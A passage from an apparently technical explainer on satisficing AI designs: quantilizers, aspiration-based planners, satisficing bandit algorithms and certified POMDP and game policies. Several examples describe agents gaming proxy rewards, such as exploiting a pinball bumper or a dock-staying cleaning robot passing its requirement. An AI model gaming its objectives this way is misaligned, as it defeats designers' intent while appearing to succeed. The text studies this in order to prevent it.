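Everitt and colleagues also speculate that a quantilising agent in the boat race could choose from many winning policies if it gave up about 20 percent of its observed reward.

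### Copying the best human demonstrations

Carey built quantilizers by ranking recorded human attempts at a task by proxy score, then training a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q. Carey compared them with imitation of all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy, using three tasks where the proxy was deliberately wrong.

In the first task, a car had to get out of a valley as fast as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The maximizer sat on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In the second, a simulated one-legged robot had to stay up and travel forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy was the game's own score, but the designer objected to earning points by trapping the ball between two bumpers,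 where it could bounce forever. The maximizer earned points that way.

The quantilizers had higher true value than the maximizer on all three tasks. On the one-legged robot task, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with a larger q barely improved on it. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

This isn't the pattern the theory predicts. The guarantee applies only to pinball, because only there can the proxy never underestimate true value. A shortage of data may explain the result. Carey had 3,835 recordings for the robot but only 901 for the car and 380 for pinball, and the top 1 percent of 380 games is about four games. The guarantee assumes that the agent can sample from the exact distribution, and a network trained on four games probably can't. So these experiments are decent evidence that staying close to human behavior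 prevents gaming the proxy, and weaker evidence that selecting the best of that behavior adds much.

### Aiming for a target

A quantilizer still ranks actions by score. Dima and colleagues do away with the ranking in their aspiration-based planner, which tries to bring the expected totals of several measured quantities into an acceptable set. With a single quantity, it works roughly as follows:

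1. The planner works backward from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected total that it can reach from each state.
2. At each step, it proposes an action by any method the designer likes.
3. If the action can still lead to the target total, the planner takes it. Otherwise it adds a second action that misses the target in the other direction, and chooses between the two with probabilities that put the average on target.
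4. After seeing what happened, it adjusts the target to what is still possible and repeats.

Suppose the shopper from the earlier example wants ten pieces of fruit. The market sells at least 12 and the corner shop has at most 8. If the planner proposes the market, it goes there half the time and buys 12, and goes to the corner shop the other half and buys 8, averaging ten. A satisficer told to get at least ten could buy far more, but this planner's target has an upper limit.

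Many policies can hit a target, so the designer can choose cautious ones. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions whose totals vary little, or that stay close to a default policy. They also suggest avoiding states from which a malfunctioning agent could make the environment very unpredictable. They recommend using these criteria to weight a random choice rather than maximizing any of them. They argue that choosing randomly among adequate actions may itself be useful, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

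The planner's guarantee covers only the quantities it measures. In the example with one trick, an agent could meet a target average score of 10 by taking the trick one time in ten and a worthless action otherwise, but the average true value would be −30. The planner has no equivalent of the 1/q bound to rule this out, so protection from unmeasured harm depends on how it proposes its actions.

Designers can also control probabilities, though, by defining a quantity that is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that its average is the event's probability. They can then require success with a probability of at least 0.95 and limit the probability of a particular accident to 0.001, but only if they have thought of that accident in advance.

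### Long plans multiply the factor

Most tasks take many decisions, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when a situation repeats. Suppose a program makes ten bank transfers and quantilizes each one separately with a q of 0.1. No single transfer becomes more than ten times as likely as it is under D, but a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely. If money disappears only when all ten transfers are in the top tenth by score, people who choose each transfer independently will produce that combination on average once in ten billion attempts, while the program will produce it every time.

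The program could instead rank whole sequences and pick once from the top tenth, which keeps the factor at 10. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the agent gains less. If the scores of the ten transfers are independent and normally distributed, choosing each transfer from its own top tenth raises the total by about 17.5 standard deviations of a single score, while choosing a whole sequence from the top tenth raises it by about 5.5.

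Another approach is to assume that harm adds up across decisions and that combinations of decisions cause no extra harm. The expected total harm then stays within 1/q times that of D, even if the agent quantilizes every decision separately. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a 2018 post by Vanessa Kosoy, develops this approach for tasks in which each decision affects the next. It makes a similar assumption that harms are independent, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. By this measure, quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. However, the assumption is strong, and it is false for the ten transfers. A capable agent with a long task can probably find many harmful combinations like that one.

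### A maximizer with a short message

Some critics think a quantilizer is just a maximizer that can send only a short message. A maximizer could choose an action by giving its position in a long list drawn at random from D. If q is 1/1,024, about one action in 1,024 is in the top fraction, so one will probably appear in the first few thousand. The maximizer can give that position in about a dozen bits, and it will score roughly as well as the quantilizer.

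The comparison also works in the other direction if D consists of random computer programs. Any plan that a ten-bit program can describe then has a probability of about one in a thousand, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will score at least as well as the best of those plans. On this argument, someone who fears what a powerful AI could do with a few bits of output should fear a quantilizer just as much.

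The mathematics seems right, but the danger of a short message depends on what it can select. If D describes human behavior, a dozen bits can pick out only one of a few thousand things a person might have done. If D is a distribution over random programs, a short message could select a program that sets off almost anything. The objection is therefore a good reason not to quantilize over random programs, but a much weaker reason not to quantilize over human actions.

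Best-of-N, drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, is a practical form of this short-message maximizer. According to one comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, it is simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good. Best-of-N has a similar ceiling because an action can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its probability is at most N × D(a). In the example with one trick, the expected true value is about 3.3 for best-of-100 but about −19.5 for best-of-1,000, which draws the trick almost one time in ten.

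### When nobody has done the task before

Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from. Records of human behavior are a natural source for tasks like driving or bookkeeping, but if no one has ever managed a task, even the top 1 percent of human attempts are failures. If people succeed at a task one time in a million, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to succeed regularly, and its expected harm can then be up to a million times that of an ordinary attempt.

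LessWrong's reference page, *Quantilization*, calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* are more optimistic about building one. They propose starting from a language model trained to predict human writing, without reinforcement learning. The agent would sample many actions from the model, estimate the score that marks the top fraction q, and then keep sampling until an action scores above it. Each action would take about 1/q samples, which is 100 when q is 0.01 but a million when q is one in a million. One commenter who thinks such an agent would be easy to build also expects it to perform too poorly to be useful.

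A language model is also an imperfect record of what people do. Another commenter points out that its training text includes a great deal of fiction, which can skew its predictions of human behavior. Small errors matter because the guarantee is relative to the distribution the agent samples from. Suppose people would take some disastrous action one time in a billion, but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer could then take it one time in a hundred. A designer who inspected a thousand samples from the model would probably not see it.

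## How much does an agent lose while it learns which actions are good enough?

A quantilizer needs a score for every action before it can rank them. An agent that starts without scores has to learn them by trying actions, and it loses reward each time it tries a bad one. The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different rates. In each round, the agent pulls one of K arms and receives a reward that varies randomly around an unknown mean. It must divide its rounds between learning about the arms and pulling the ones that look good.

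Let μ(t) be the mean reward of the arm pulled in round t, μ* the mean of the best arm, and S the threshold. Summing over all rounds,

regret = Σ (μ* − μ(t)),

satisficing regret = Σ max(S − μ(t), 0).

Suppose three arms have means of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.7. An agent that settles on the 0.8 arm for 1,000 rounds has ordinary regret of 100 and no satisficing regret. If it settled on the 0.5 arm, its ordinary regret would be 400 and its satisficing regret 200. A surplus in one round doesn't cancel a shortfall in another. If the agent alternates between the 0.9 and 0.5 arms for 1,000 rounds, its expected reward averages 0.7 per round, but its satisficing regret is still 100.

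The agent can't calculate either figure, because both depend on means it doesn't know. They are yardsticks for comparing algorithms.

### Why ordinary regret keeps growing

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that an algorithm that does well on every bandit problem of a given type must have a regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, work out the case where rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If an arm's mean is Δ below the best, the agent must in the long run pull it at least about

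(2σ²/Δ²) × ln T

times. If σ is 0.5, that means about 690 pulls of the 0.8 arm in a million rounds and about 1,040 in a billion.

The logarithm appears because the agent can be wrong about an arm it has stopped pulling. After n pulls, the probability that a better arm has looked this bad by chance is roughly e^(−nΔ²/2σ²). If the agent drops a better arm for good, it loses an amount proportional to T. To keep the expected loss from growing with T, n has to grow in proportion to ln T.

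A satisficer that has settled on the 0.8 arm doesn't need to find out whether another arm is better. It can only be wrong if its own arm falls short of 0.7, and every pull gives it more evidence about that, so it can discover a mistake without going back to the arms it rejected.

A maximizer can also have bounded regret if it is given enough information. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) studied a maximizer that chooses between two arms and is given the best mean and the gap Δ between the arms, but not which arm is which. Its regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, however long it runs, and no algorithm with the same information can do better than 1/Δ. With a gap of 0.1, those limits are about 160 and 10. So a satisficer's advantage comes from always having a fixed number, its threshold, to compare an arm with. A maximizer could use the best mean this way, but rarely knows it in advance.

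The threshold helps only if the algorithm uses it. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) points out that an ordinary bandit algorithm keeps returning to bad arms, so its satisficing regret keeps growing. In the example, such an algorithm must pull the 0.5 arm about 3.1 × ln T times and lose 0.2 each time. Testing every arm for a while and then committing to one is worse. A 1 percent chance of committing to the 0.5 arm means an average loss of 0.002 per round, or 2,000 over a million rounds.

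### How SELECT finds an arm and tests it

Feng and colleagues' algorithm, SELECT, uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to suggest arms and then checks them. One suitable choice is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound," which pulls the arm whose average reward plus a margin of error is highest. SELECT works in phases. With a finite number of arms, phase i goes as follows:

1. Run the ordinary algorithm for 4^i rounds, then pick one of those rounds at random. The arm pulled in that round is the candidate. A good algorithm spends most of its time on good arms, so the candidate is probably good.
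2. Pull the candidate another 4^i times.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound, which is the candidate's average reward in n test pulls minus a margin of √(4 ln n / n). Keep pulling the candidate while this bound is at least S. Once it drops below S, discard the candidate and start the next phase.

Suppose each arm's average in the test equals its true mean. In phase 4, the margin after 256 pulls is about 0.29, so even the 0.9 arm fails, with a bound of 0.61. In phase 5, the margin is 0.16, so the 0.9 arm passes but the 0.8 arm fails. The 0.8 arm passes in phase 6, after 4,096 pulls. The check therefore rejects some good arms for lack of evidence, but in return it removes bad ones quickly. Once step 3 begins, a bad candidate lasts about one more pull on average.

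The total satisficing regret stays finite because long phases are unlikely to end. Each phase that occurs adds about twice as much regret as the one before. But once the phases are long enough, the chance that another follows is at most one in four. Each further phase then adds, on average, about half as much regret as the previous one, so the sum converges.

The result depends on how far the best arm is above the threshold, a distance that Feng and colleagues call the exceeding gap:

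expected satisficing regret ≤ K/(μ* − S), times logarithmic factors.

This bound doesn't depend on T. They also prove that for any algorithm and any small gap, there is a K-armed problem on which the algorithm loses at least a constant multiple of K/(μ* − S), so the bound can be improved only in its logarithmic factors. In the example, K/(μ* − S) is 3/0.2, or 15. If the designer raises the threshold to 0.89, it becomes 300. As the threshold approaches the best mean, this bound grows without limit, and a different bound that grows roughly with √(KT) applies instead. An agent therefore loses most of the advantage of accepting a good enough action when its threshold is almost as high as the best mean.

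Earlier algorithms had trouble with arms just below the threshold. Ruling out an arm with a mean of 0.699 can take about a million pulls and add about 1,000 to satisficing regret. A continuum of options, such as prices, always includes arms like that. SELECT avoids the problem by dropping any arm it can't show to be good, without having to show that the arm is bad. In a pricing simulation based on real avocado sales, SELECT outperformed the other algorithms tested, and its satisficing regret leveled off.

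If the threshold is 0.95, no arm in the example can reach it. SELECT then keeps starting longer phases, and its ordinary regret stays within logarithmic factors of the ordinary algorithm's. This is a sensible fallback for a shop setting prices, but it is less suitable for safety, because a threshold set too high makes SELECT close to a maximizer. Even when the threshold is reachable, SELECT gets its candidates from an algorithm that looks for the highest reward. SELECT also has no equivalent of a quantilizer's 1/q bound, which limits how much more likely an action can become.

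The constant bound also covers only the average loss. Feng and colleagues show that on some two-armed problems SELECT can lose at least T/14 over T rounds, and they consider the probability of this too slow to shrink as T grows. The minimum they prove for that probability is about 10⁻⁴² for a thousand rounds, so the theorem alone is no reason to worry. Their variant SELECT-LITE makes large losses rarer by lengthening its phases more slowly and using wider margins, and its expected satisficing regret is still constant.

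### With many arms, the best one may be out of reach

SELECT's bound grows with the number of arms, so it is of little use when there are millions. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the agent starts with probabilities for how good each arm might be. In the paper's simplest example, each arm gives a fixed reward that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and one pull reveals it. After t pulls, the chance of having found the best of K arms is at most t/K. But the agent finds an arm with a reward of at least 0.95 after about 20 pulls on average, whether there are a thousand arms or a billion.

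Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm, pulls each arm with the probability that the arm is the best. It does badly with infinitely many arms. Some untried arm is always better than those already tried, so the algorithm never pulls the same arm twice. Russo and Van Roy's version, satisficing Thompson sampling, instead pulls each arm with the probability that it is the first good-enough one.

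They compare the two using discounted regret, in which a loss t rounds in the future counts α^t as much as a loss now. With infinitely many arms, the losses are

- 1/(2(1 − α)) for Thompson sampling, and
- at most 1/√(1 − α) for the satisficing version, with a suitable tolerance.

If the discount factor α is 0.9999, roughly the next 10,000 rounds matter. Thompson sampling loses 5,000 units of reward, as much as pulling arms at random, while satisficing Thompson sampling loses at most 100.

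Their general theorem explains the difference through information. Let D be how far below the best reward the agent is willing to settle. They define satisficing regret as the discounted sum of μ* − D − reward, so here a surplus does offset a shortfall. The theorem states that

satisficing regret ≤ √(Γ × I / (1 − α²)).

The quantity I is the information needed to identify the target arm, and Γ measures how much reward the agent gives up per unit of information gained. Identifying the best of a million equally likely arms takes about 20 bits. Identifying the first arm within 0.05 of the best takes about 5.7 bits, even if there are infinitely many arms.

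Settling for a good-enough arm reduces the agent's loss more when such arms are common. When rewards are noisy and a share δ of the arms is good enough, the bound on the loss grows with 1/√δ, and Russo and Van Roy construct cases in which no algorithm can do substantially better. The agent can therefore still lose a lot if only one arm in a million is good enough.

An agent can lose less during the search if it knows how the actions resemble each other. Russo and Van Roy simulated a choice among 400 advertisements, some of which shared features. Over the first 50 rounds, satisficing Thompson sampling earned an average of 1.21 per round, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling. A satisficing version that ignored the shared features earned 0.79.

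"The first arm within 0.05 of the best" is a target chosen by hand, and another target with the same tolerance might take less information to learn. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) therefore proposes that the agent construct its own target, and argues that such a target could work much better than one chosen by hand.

### When arms change or use up a budget

The constant bound for SELECT requires arms whose means never change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) prove in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* that the bound can fail after a single change at an unknown time. If the arms go through L ≥ 2 stable periods, the best achievable satisficing regret grows in proportion to L × ln T. Over a long run, an agent that abandons its arm after a few bad rewards will often abandon a good one by mistake, but an agent that waits for stronger evidence loses more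 when its arm does fall below the threshold. A constant bound is still possible if one arm stays above the threshold throughout and no arm ever falls from above it to below it.

When resources are limited, an agent can also earn the highest possible total reward and still have satisficing regret. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, give an example that works for any even number of rounds. With 1,000 rounds, the agent has 500 units of a resource. One arm gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit, and the other gives no reward and uses nothing. The best possible average reward is 0.5 per round, and the threshold is 0.25. An agent that alternates between the arms earns 500, the maximum, so its ordinary regret is zero. But it falls 0.25 short of the threshold in each of the 500 rounds when it picks the second arm, so its satisficing regret is 125.

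The agent could instead toss a coin in every round. Each round then has an expected reward of 0.5, and satisficing regret is zero for as long as the resource lasts. Regret is calculated from this expected reward rather than from what the agent receives. About half of the rounds would still give no reward, so someone who needs a payment every day would see little difference between the two plans.

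Tossing a coin could also use up the 500 units early, so the new algorithm, SELECTwK, holds back a reserve. This reserve grows roughly with √T and becomes a negligible share of the budget over a long run. SELECTwK gets a candidate by averaging an ordinary algorithm's choices into one lottery over arms and adding a small chance of doing nothing. It then tests a lower bound on the lottery's reward and an upper bound on the lottery's use of each resource.

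If some lottery exceeds the threshold within the budget, expected satisficing regret again has a bound that doesn't depend on T. When SELECTwK relies on a typical ordinary algorithm, this bound grows with the square of 1/(μ* − S), where μ* is now the best average reward that the budget allows. If the ordinary algorithm also keeps its rewards fairly even from round to round, the bound grows only in proportion to 1/(μ* − S). If no lottery within the budget meets the threshold, SELECTwK has about the same ordinary regret as the algorithm it relies on, just as SELECT does.

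### What a good-enough agent can forget

In a bandit problem, the agent only needs to keep a few statistics about each arm. But when part of the world's state is hidden, what the agent should do next can depend on the whole history of its observations. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much of that history an agent must keep track of if its average regret is low.

Nayebi turns the question into a series of bets. The agent sees a history and a planned sequence of actions, and bets on whether some observable event will follow. Its regret on a bet is

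1 − (its chance of winning) / (the chance of winning with the better bet).

In the earlier pump example, a sound pump is silent on four listens out of five and a cracked one on one out of five. If a sound pump runs when started and a cracked one doesn't, the probability that the pump will run is about 94 percent after two silences, and 20 percent after two noises and then a silence. Both histories end in silence, so an agent that remembers only the last sound has to bet the same way in both.

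If the two histories are equally common, that agent does best by betting that the pump will run. It has no regret after the two silences. After the other history, it wins 20 percent of the time when it could have won 80 percent, a regret of 0.75. Its average regret is 0.375.

Nayebi's theorem generalizes this. Suppose that one history makes an event at least γ more likely than even odds, and another makes it at least γ less likely. Let p be the share of cases in which the agent's memory treats two such histories as the same. Then

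average regret ≥ p × 2γ/(1 + 2γ).

For the pump, γ is 0.3 and p is 1, which gives 0.375 again. Any agent with a lower average regret must have a memory that differs between the two histories. Nayebi takes this as evidence that competent agents need internal states that work like beliefs about what will happen next.

The theorem also shows how much an agent can leave out and still be good enough. If only one bet in ten is about the pump, ignoring the difference produces an average regret of 0.0375. An agent permitted an average of 0.05 could ignore it and still pass. Because the average counts every bet equally, the agent could pass while ignoring the difference that matters most, unless the designer includes enough bets that depend on it.

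An absolute threshold can be even less demanding. If the agent only has to win 55 percent of its bets on the pump, it can pass by always betting that the pump will run, which wins 57 percent of the time without listening. Nayebi rules out some trivial strategies like this by assuming that the tests include enough confident predictions in both directions, but a designer would have to make sure that the real tests do.

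Nayebi's bets are also about observations rather than true value, so an agent could predict a faulty sensor's readings perfectly without representing the sensor's errors.

### A false reward can pass every test

The regret bounds for learning agents assume that the observed reward is an unbiased, though noisy, sample of true value, so an agent can learn an arm's true value by pulling it enough times. Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem shows that no useful guarantee is possible without some assumption about how observed reward relates to true value.

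Suppose the three-armed example has a fourth arm, whose observed rewards average 0.95 although its true mean is 0.1. In phase 5 of SELECT, its lower confidence bound would be about 0.79, which is above the threshold of 0.7, so the agent would probably keep pulling it indefinitely. Its satisficing regret would be zero according to the observed rewards, but 600 per thousand rounds in true value. The regret bounds show that an agent loses less while learning to settle than while learning to maximize, but they don't show that settling is safer.

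In the earlier example with glitches, a satisficer with a modest threshold was mostly safe because glitches were rare and it picked at random among acceptable actions. SELECT doesn't have this protection because the algorithm that suggests its candidates searches for the highest observed reward, which comes from the false arm in the four-armed example.

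## Can a policy be certified when the agent cannot see the whole state?

SELECT tests an action by trying it many times, so it learns that an action is bad only after incurring the losses. An agent that has a model of its environment can instead check a whole policy by calculation before it acts. When part of the state is hidden, that model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the difficulty of the check depends on which property of the policy the agent checks.

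No algorithm can correctly decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a target, such as a robot's charging station, with a probability above a given threshold. Even approximating the answer is undecidable, according to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024). But if a given policy has finite memory, a computer can check whether it reaches the target often enough by solving a set of linear equations.

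The first question is harder because the best policy may have to remember a history that grows without limit. But a policy that only has to beat a threshold needs only finite memory. If its probability of reaching the target is above 0.9, its probability of doing so within some finite number of steps is also above 0.9. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves that finite memory is also enough to beat a threshold for staying out of bad states forever.

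A program could therefore list every finite-memory policy, smallest first, and check each one. It will eventually find a good enough policy if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever, and no general method can determine that the search should stop.

### Turning a policy into a Markov chain

A finite-memory policy can take the form of a finite-state controller, which has a set of memory nodes, a rule that picks an action from the current node and observation, and a rule that picks the next node. *My Brain is Full* (2013) describes a 1998 algorithm by Hansen that represents policies this way and improves them by adding, changing and removing nodes. The representation also makes a policy easy to evaluate.

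To check a controller, pair each state s of the world with each memory node n. The observation in state s is O(s), so the controller takes the action a = γ(n, O(s)) and moves to the node δ(n, O(s)). The probability of going from one pair to another is then

P((s, n) → (s′, n′)) = P(s′ | s, a) if n′ = δ(n, O(s)), and 0 otherwise.

The controller fixes every choice in advance, so the pairs of world state and controller node form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A world with 1,000 states and a controller with 10 nodes give a chain of 10,000 pairs. The check requires only a model that gives the probabilities, not the world's actual state.

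Let v(x) be the probability of reaching the target from pair x. It is 1 if x is already at the target. For every other pair,

v(x) = Σ P(x → y) × v(y), summing over all pairs y.

If these equations have several solutions, the smallest gives the true probabilities. For example, a pair that leads only to itself gives the equation v = v, which any number solves, but the probability of reaching the target from that pair is 0. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the whole check takes time polynomial in the size of the POMDP and the controller.

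### The tiger problem

The same method works for rewards. In a standard example, also used in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023), an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and a report of where the tiger is. Suppose each report is right 85 percent of the time, errors are independent, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

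Consider the rule "listen until one side leads by two reports, then open the other door." Let v(d) be the expected value of carrying on when true reports outnumber false ones by d. Then v(2) = 10 and v(−2) = −100, and for d between them

v(d) = −1 + 0.85 × v(d + 1) + 0.15 × v(d − 1).

This gives three equations, for d = −1, 0 and 1. Substituting the equations for d = −1 and d = 1 into the one for d = 0 gives v(0) = 2.975 + 0.255 × v(0), so v(0) is about 4.0. If the designer's threshold is 3, the rule passes, and a satisficer can use it without looking for a better one. The table compares this rule with rules that wait for other leads.

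| Required lead | Chance of the correct door | Average number of listens | Value if hearing is 85% accurate | Value if hearing is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 1.0 | −7.5 | −24.0 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 | −10.5 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 | −4.4 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 | −2.9 |

The chances and the numbers of listens in the table assume 85 percent accuracy. Waiting for a lead of three gives the highest average score of these rules, about 1.2 more per game than a lead of two. A lead of two also means opening the tiger's door in about 3 percent of games, a risk that the average score doesn't show. A designer who cares more about avoiding the tiger than about the average score could require the chance of meeting it to be below 1 percent. By the same equations, a lead of three meets that requirement and a lead of two does not.

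The last column shows what happens if the model is wrong and hearing is right only 70 percent of the time. The certified rule then loses about 10.5 per game, and none of the rules makes a profit. The certificate's arithmetic is still correct, but it assumes the wrong accuracy. Even a small error could make the certificate false. The lead of two is worth exactly 3 when hearing is right five times in six, or 83.3 percent, so overestimating the accuracy by two percentage points would be enough.

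One remedy is to check a range of models. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with Storm, a program that checks probabilistic models and accepts intervals in place of exact probabilities. If hearing is between 80 and 90 percent accurate, a lead of three is worth at least about 3.5, so it passes throughout that range. A lead of two could be worth as little as 0.6. Someone still has to justify the interval, and it doesn't cover possibilities the model leaves out, such as a second tiger.

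### Searching among small controllers

Limiting the controller's memory makes the first question decidable. How hard it is to answer then depends on the required probability. The table shows the three versions that Asadi and colleagues compare.

| Required probability of reaching the target | Any policy | Fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| As close to 1 as anyone asks | Undecidable | NP-complete |
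| At least a given threshold below 1 | Undecidable | ETR-complete |

EXPTIME problems can take exponential time. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take exponential time. ETR, the existential theory of the reals, is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It is relevant here because a controller may choose its actions at random, and the unknown probabilities are real numbers that are multiplied together. Whether ETR problems belong to NP is a major open question.

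Controllers that never randomize are finite in number, and each one is easy to check, but there are many of them. With three actions, two observations and five memory nodes, there are 15¹⁰ ways to fill in the two rules, or about 577 billion controllers.

An example adapted from Asadi and colleagues shows why the first two rows of the table differ. An agent that observes nothing can either wait or commit. Each time it waits, the world has a one-in-two chance of becoming ready, after which it stays ready. Committing succeeds if the world is ready and fails forever if it isn't. If the agent commits after n waits, it succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A maximizer has no best policy because one more wait always helps, but an agent with a threshold of 0.999 can commit after ten waits.

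### A planner that needs no trust

In practice, planners that simulate many possible futures often find good policies for POMDPs, but they give no guarantee. Chakraborty and colleagues combine such a planner with a checker in a method called CPLUS, which works as follows:

1. The planner recommends actions after a few short histories.
2. A learning algorithm generalizes these recommendations into a small finite-state controller.
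3. Storm calculates the controller's probability of staying safe. If this exceeds the threshold, CPLUS returns the controller and stops.
4. Otherwise, Storm returns a set of paths that lead to bad states. CPLUS looks along them for a point where the controller and the planner disagree, asks the planner for more recommendations there, and builds a new controller.

In the paper's example, a robot moves around a grid of twelve cells and sees only the color of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays put. The robot has to avoid red cells and stay on the grid with probability above 0.7. The first controller always moves the robot right. Storm rejects it because four successful moves take the robot off the grid, which happens with probability 0.66. The second controller moves the robot right three times and then up and down between safe cells. It passes because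 the robot stays safe with probability 0.9³, or 0.729.

If the planner's advice is bad, CPLUS may fail or never finish, but it won't return a controller that misses the threshold in the model. It is certain to finish if the planner's policy meets the threshold with a small margin and needs only finite memory. This approach is attractive for safety because the designer has to trust only the model, the checker and the stated requirement.

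An agent can still game the stated requirement. A cleaning robot that must only avoid breaking things can pass by never leaving its dock. CPLUS can also handle requirements to reach a target while avoiding bad states, which would rule out this trick if the designer thinks to add a target.

Software for such checks is less mature than the theory. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 comparison of verification tools and describes support for POMDPs and other advanced models as in its infancy. The POMDP category had three participating tools and three test problems.

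### Showing that nothing better exists

An agent can't tell from repeated failed searches alone whether its threshold is too high. To find out, it needs an upper limit on what any policy could achieve, including policies with unlimited memory. In *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) calculate such limits from the agent's beliefs, the probabilities it assigns to each hidden state.

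Beliefs change with every observation, and there can be infinitely many of them, so the method keeps only a finite selection. It replaces every other belief with a weighted mix of selected ones. This is like giving the agent extra information, so it never lowers the value. The simplified problem therefore never underestimates what the agent can achieve, and if the agent cannot reach a threshold there, it cannot reach it in the real problem.

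In the tiger problem, suppose we keep only three beliefs, namely that the tiger is certainly on the left, that it is certainly on the right, and that both sides are equally likely. Certainty is worth 10. Let U be the limit for an agent that starts out undecided. After one report, the agent is 85 percent sure, which is a mix of 30 percent "undecided" and 70 percent "certain." So

U = −1 + 0.3 × U + 0.7 × 10,

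which gives U ≈ 8.6. No policy can be worth more than that, and an agent with a threshold of 9 can give up. Adding the beliefs that follow a lead of one lowers the limit to 6.9, and adding those that follow a lead of two lowers it to 5.4. Since a lead of three is worth about 5.2, the two calculations together show that this rule is within 0.3 of the best possible policy.

Because the question is undecidable, no method of this kind can always settle it. In a nine-state example, Bork and colleagues show that the best policy without memory reaches the target with a probability of about 0.58. A policy that behaves differently on its first step reaches about 0.64. Some policy reaches 0.65, but none reaches 0.7.

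Upper limits are also useful when the policy belongs to an adversary. To certify that a building is secure, a checker has to show that no intruder, however good their memory, has more than a small chance of reaching the vault.

### Games with hidden cards

An opponent in a card game hides cards and can choose any strategy, so the player can't assign reliable probabilities to what the opponent will do. A certificate for a game therefore has to hold against any strategy the opponent might choose. The usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so.

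Checking this used to require knowing the whole game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, do it with only part of the tree. Wherever exploration stops, they record a lower and an upper bound on what the rest of that branch could pay. The strategies form an ε-equilibrium if, for every player,

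The most the player could get by deviating, calculated with the upper bounds, is at most ε more than what the player gets by following the strategy, calculated with the lower bounds.

For example, suppose a plaintiff can accept a settlement of $50,000 or go to trial, where the law caps damages at $40,000. The trial could unfold in millions of ways, but we don't need to explore them to know that settling is the best choice. If the cap were $60,000, the certificate would show that settling is at most $10,000 worse than the best choice. Checking the certificate takes time proportional to the size of the explored part of the tree, no matter how large the rest is.

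How much of the game tree a certificate must include depends on what the players can see. Let N be the number of possible endings. In a game with no hidden information or chance, where the players take turns in a regular tree, about √N nodes are enough, or roughly a million for a game with a trillion endings. Games in which each player makes a single hidden choice also have small certificates, of about √N × log N/ε² nodes when the players have similar numbers of options. Longer games have small certificates too if the players learn little along the way.

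Small certificates don't always exist. Zhang and Sandholm give the example of repeated matching pennies. In each round, two players choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Only the second player learns what the other chose after each round. Any certificate with a small ε for this game must include nearly the whole game tree. Finding small certificates is also hard in general. An algorithm that can learn the game only by exploring it can need time exponential in the size of the smallest certificate.

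The experiments were more encouraging. In Goofspiel, players bid for a series of prizes. For a version with about two million nodes in its game tree, the certificate needed 0.2 percent of the tree when one player could see the other's bids. When bids were hidden, it needed 8.5 percent, almost forty times as many nodes. Zhang and Sandholm also solved a small poker game exactly, even though unlimited raises made its tree infinite. Their algorithm never had to explore more than twelve raises in a row.

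These certificates assume that the payoff bounds are correct and that the probabilities of chance events, such as the deal of the cards, are known. In *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2021) drop the second assumption and estimate the probabilities by playing the game repeatedly. After t plays, their bounds are all correct with probability at least 1 − 2/t², or 99.98 percent when t is 100. In the two-player version, the best gap they can certify shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log t/t), and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general. On two small games, they got useful certificates after fewer plays than there were nodes in the game tree.

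### Certificates from data

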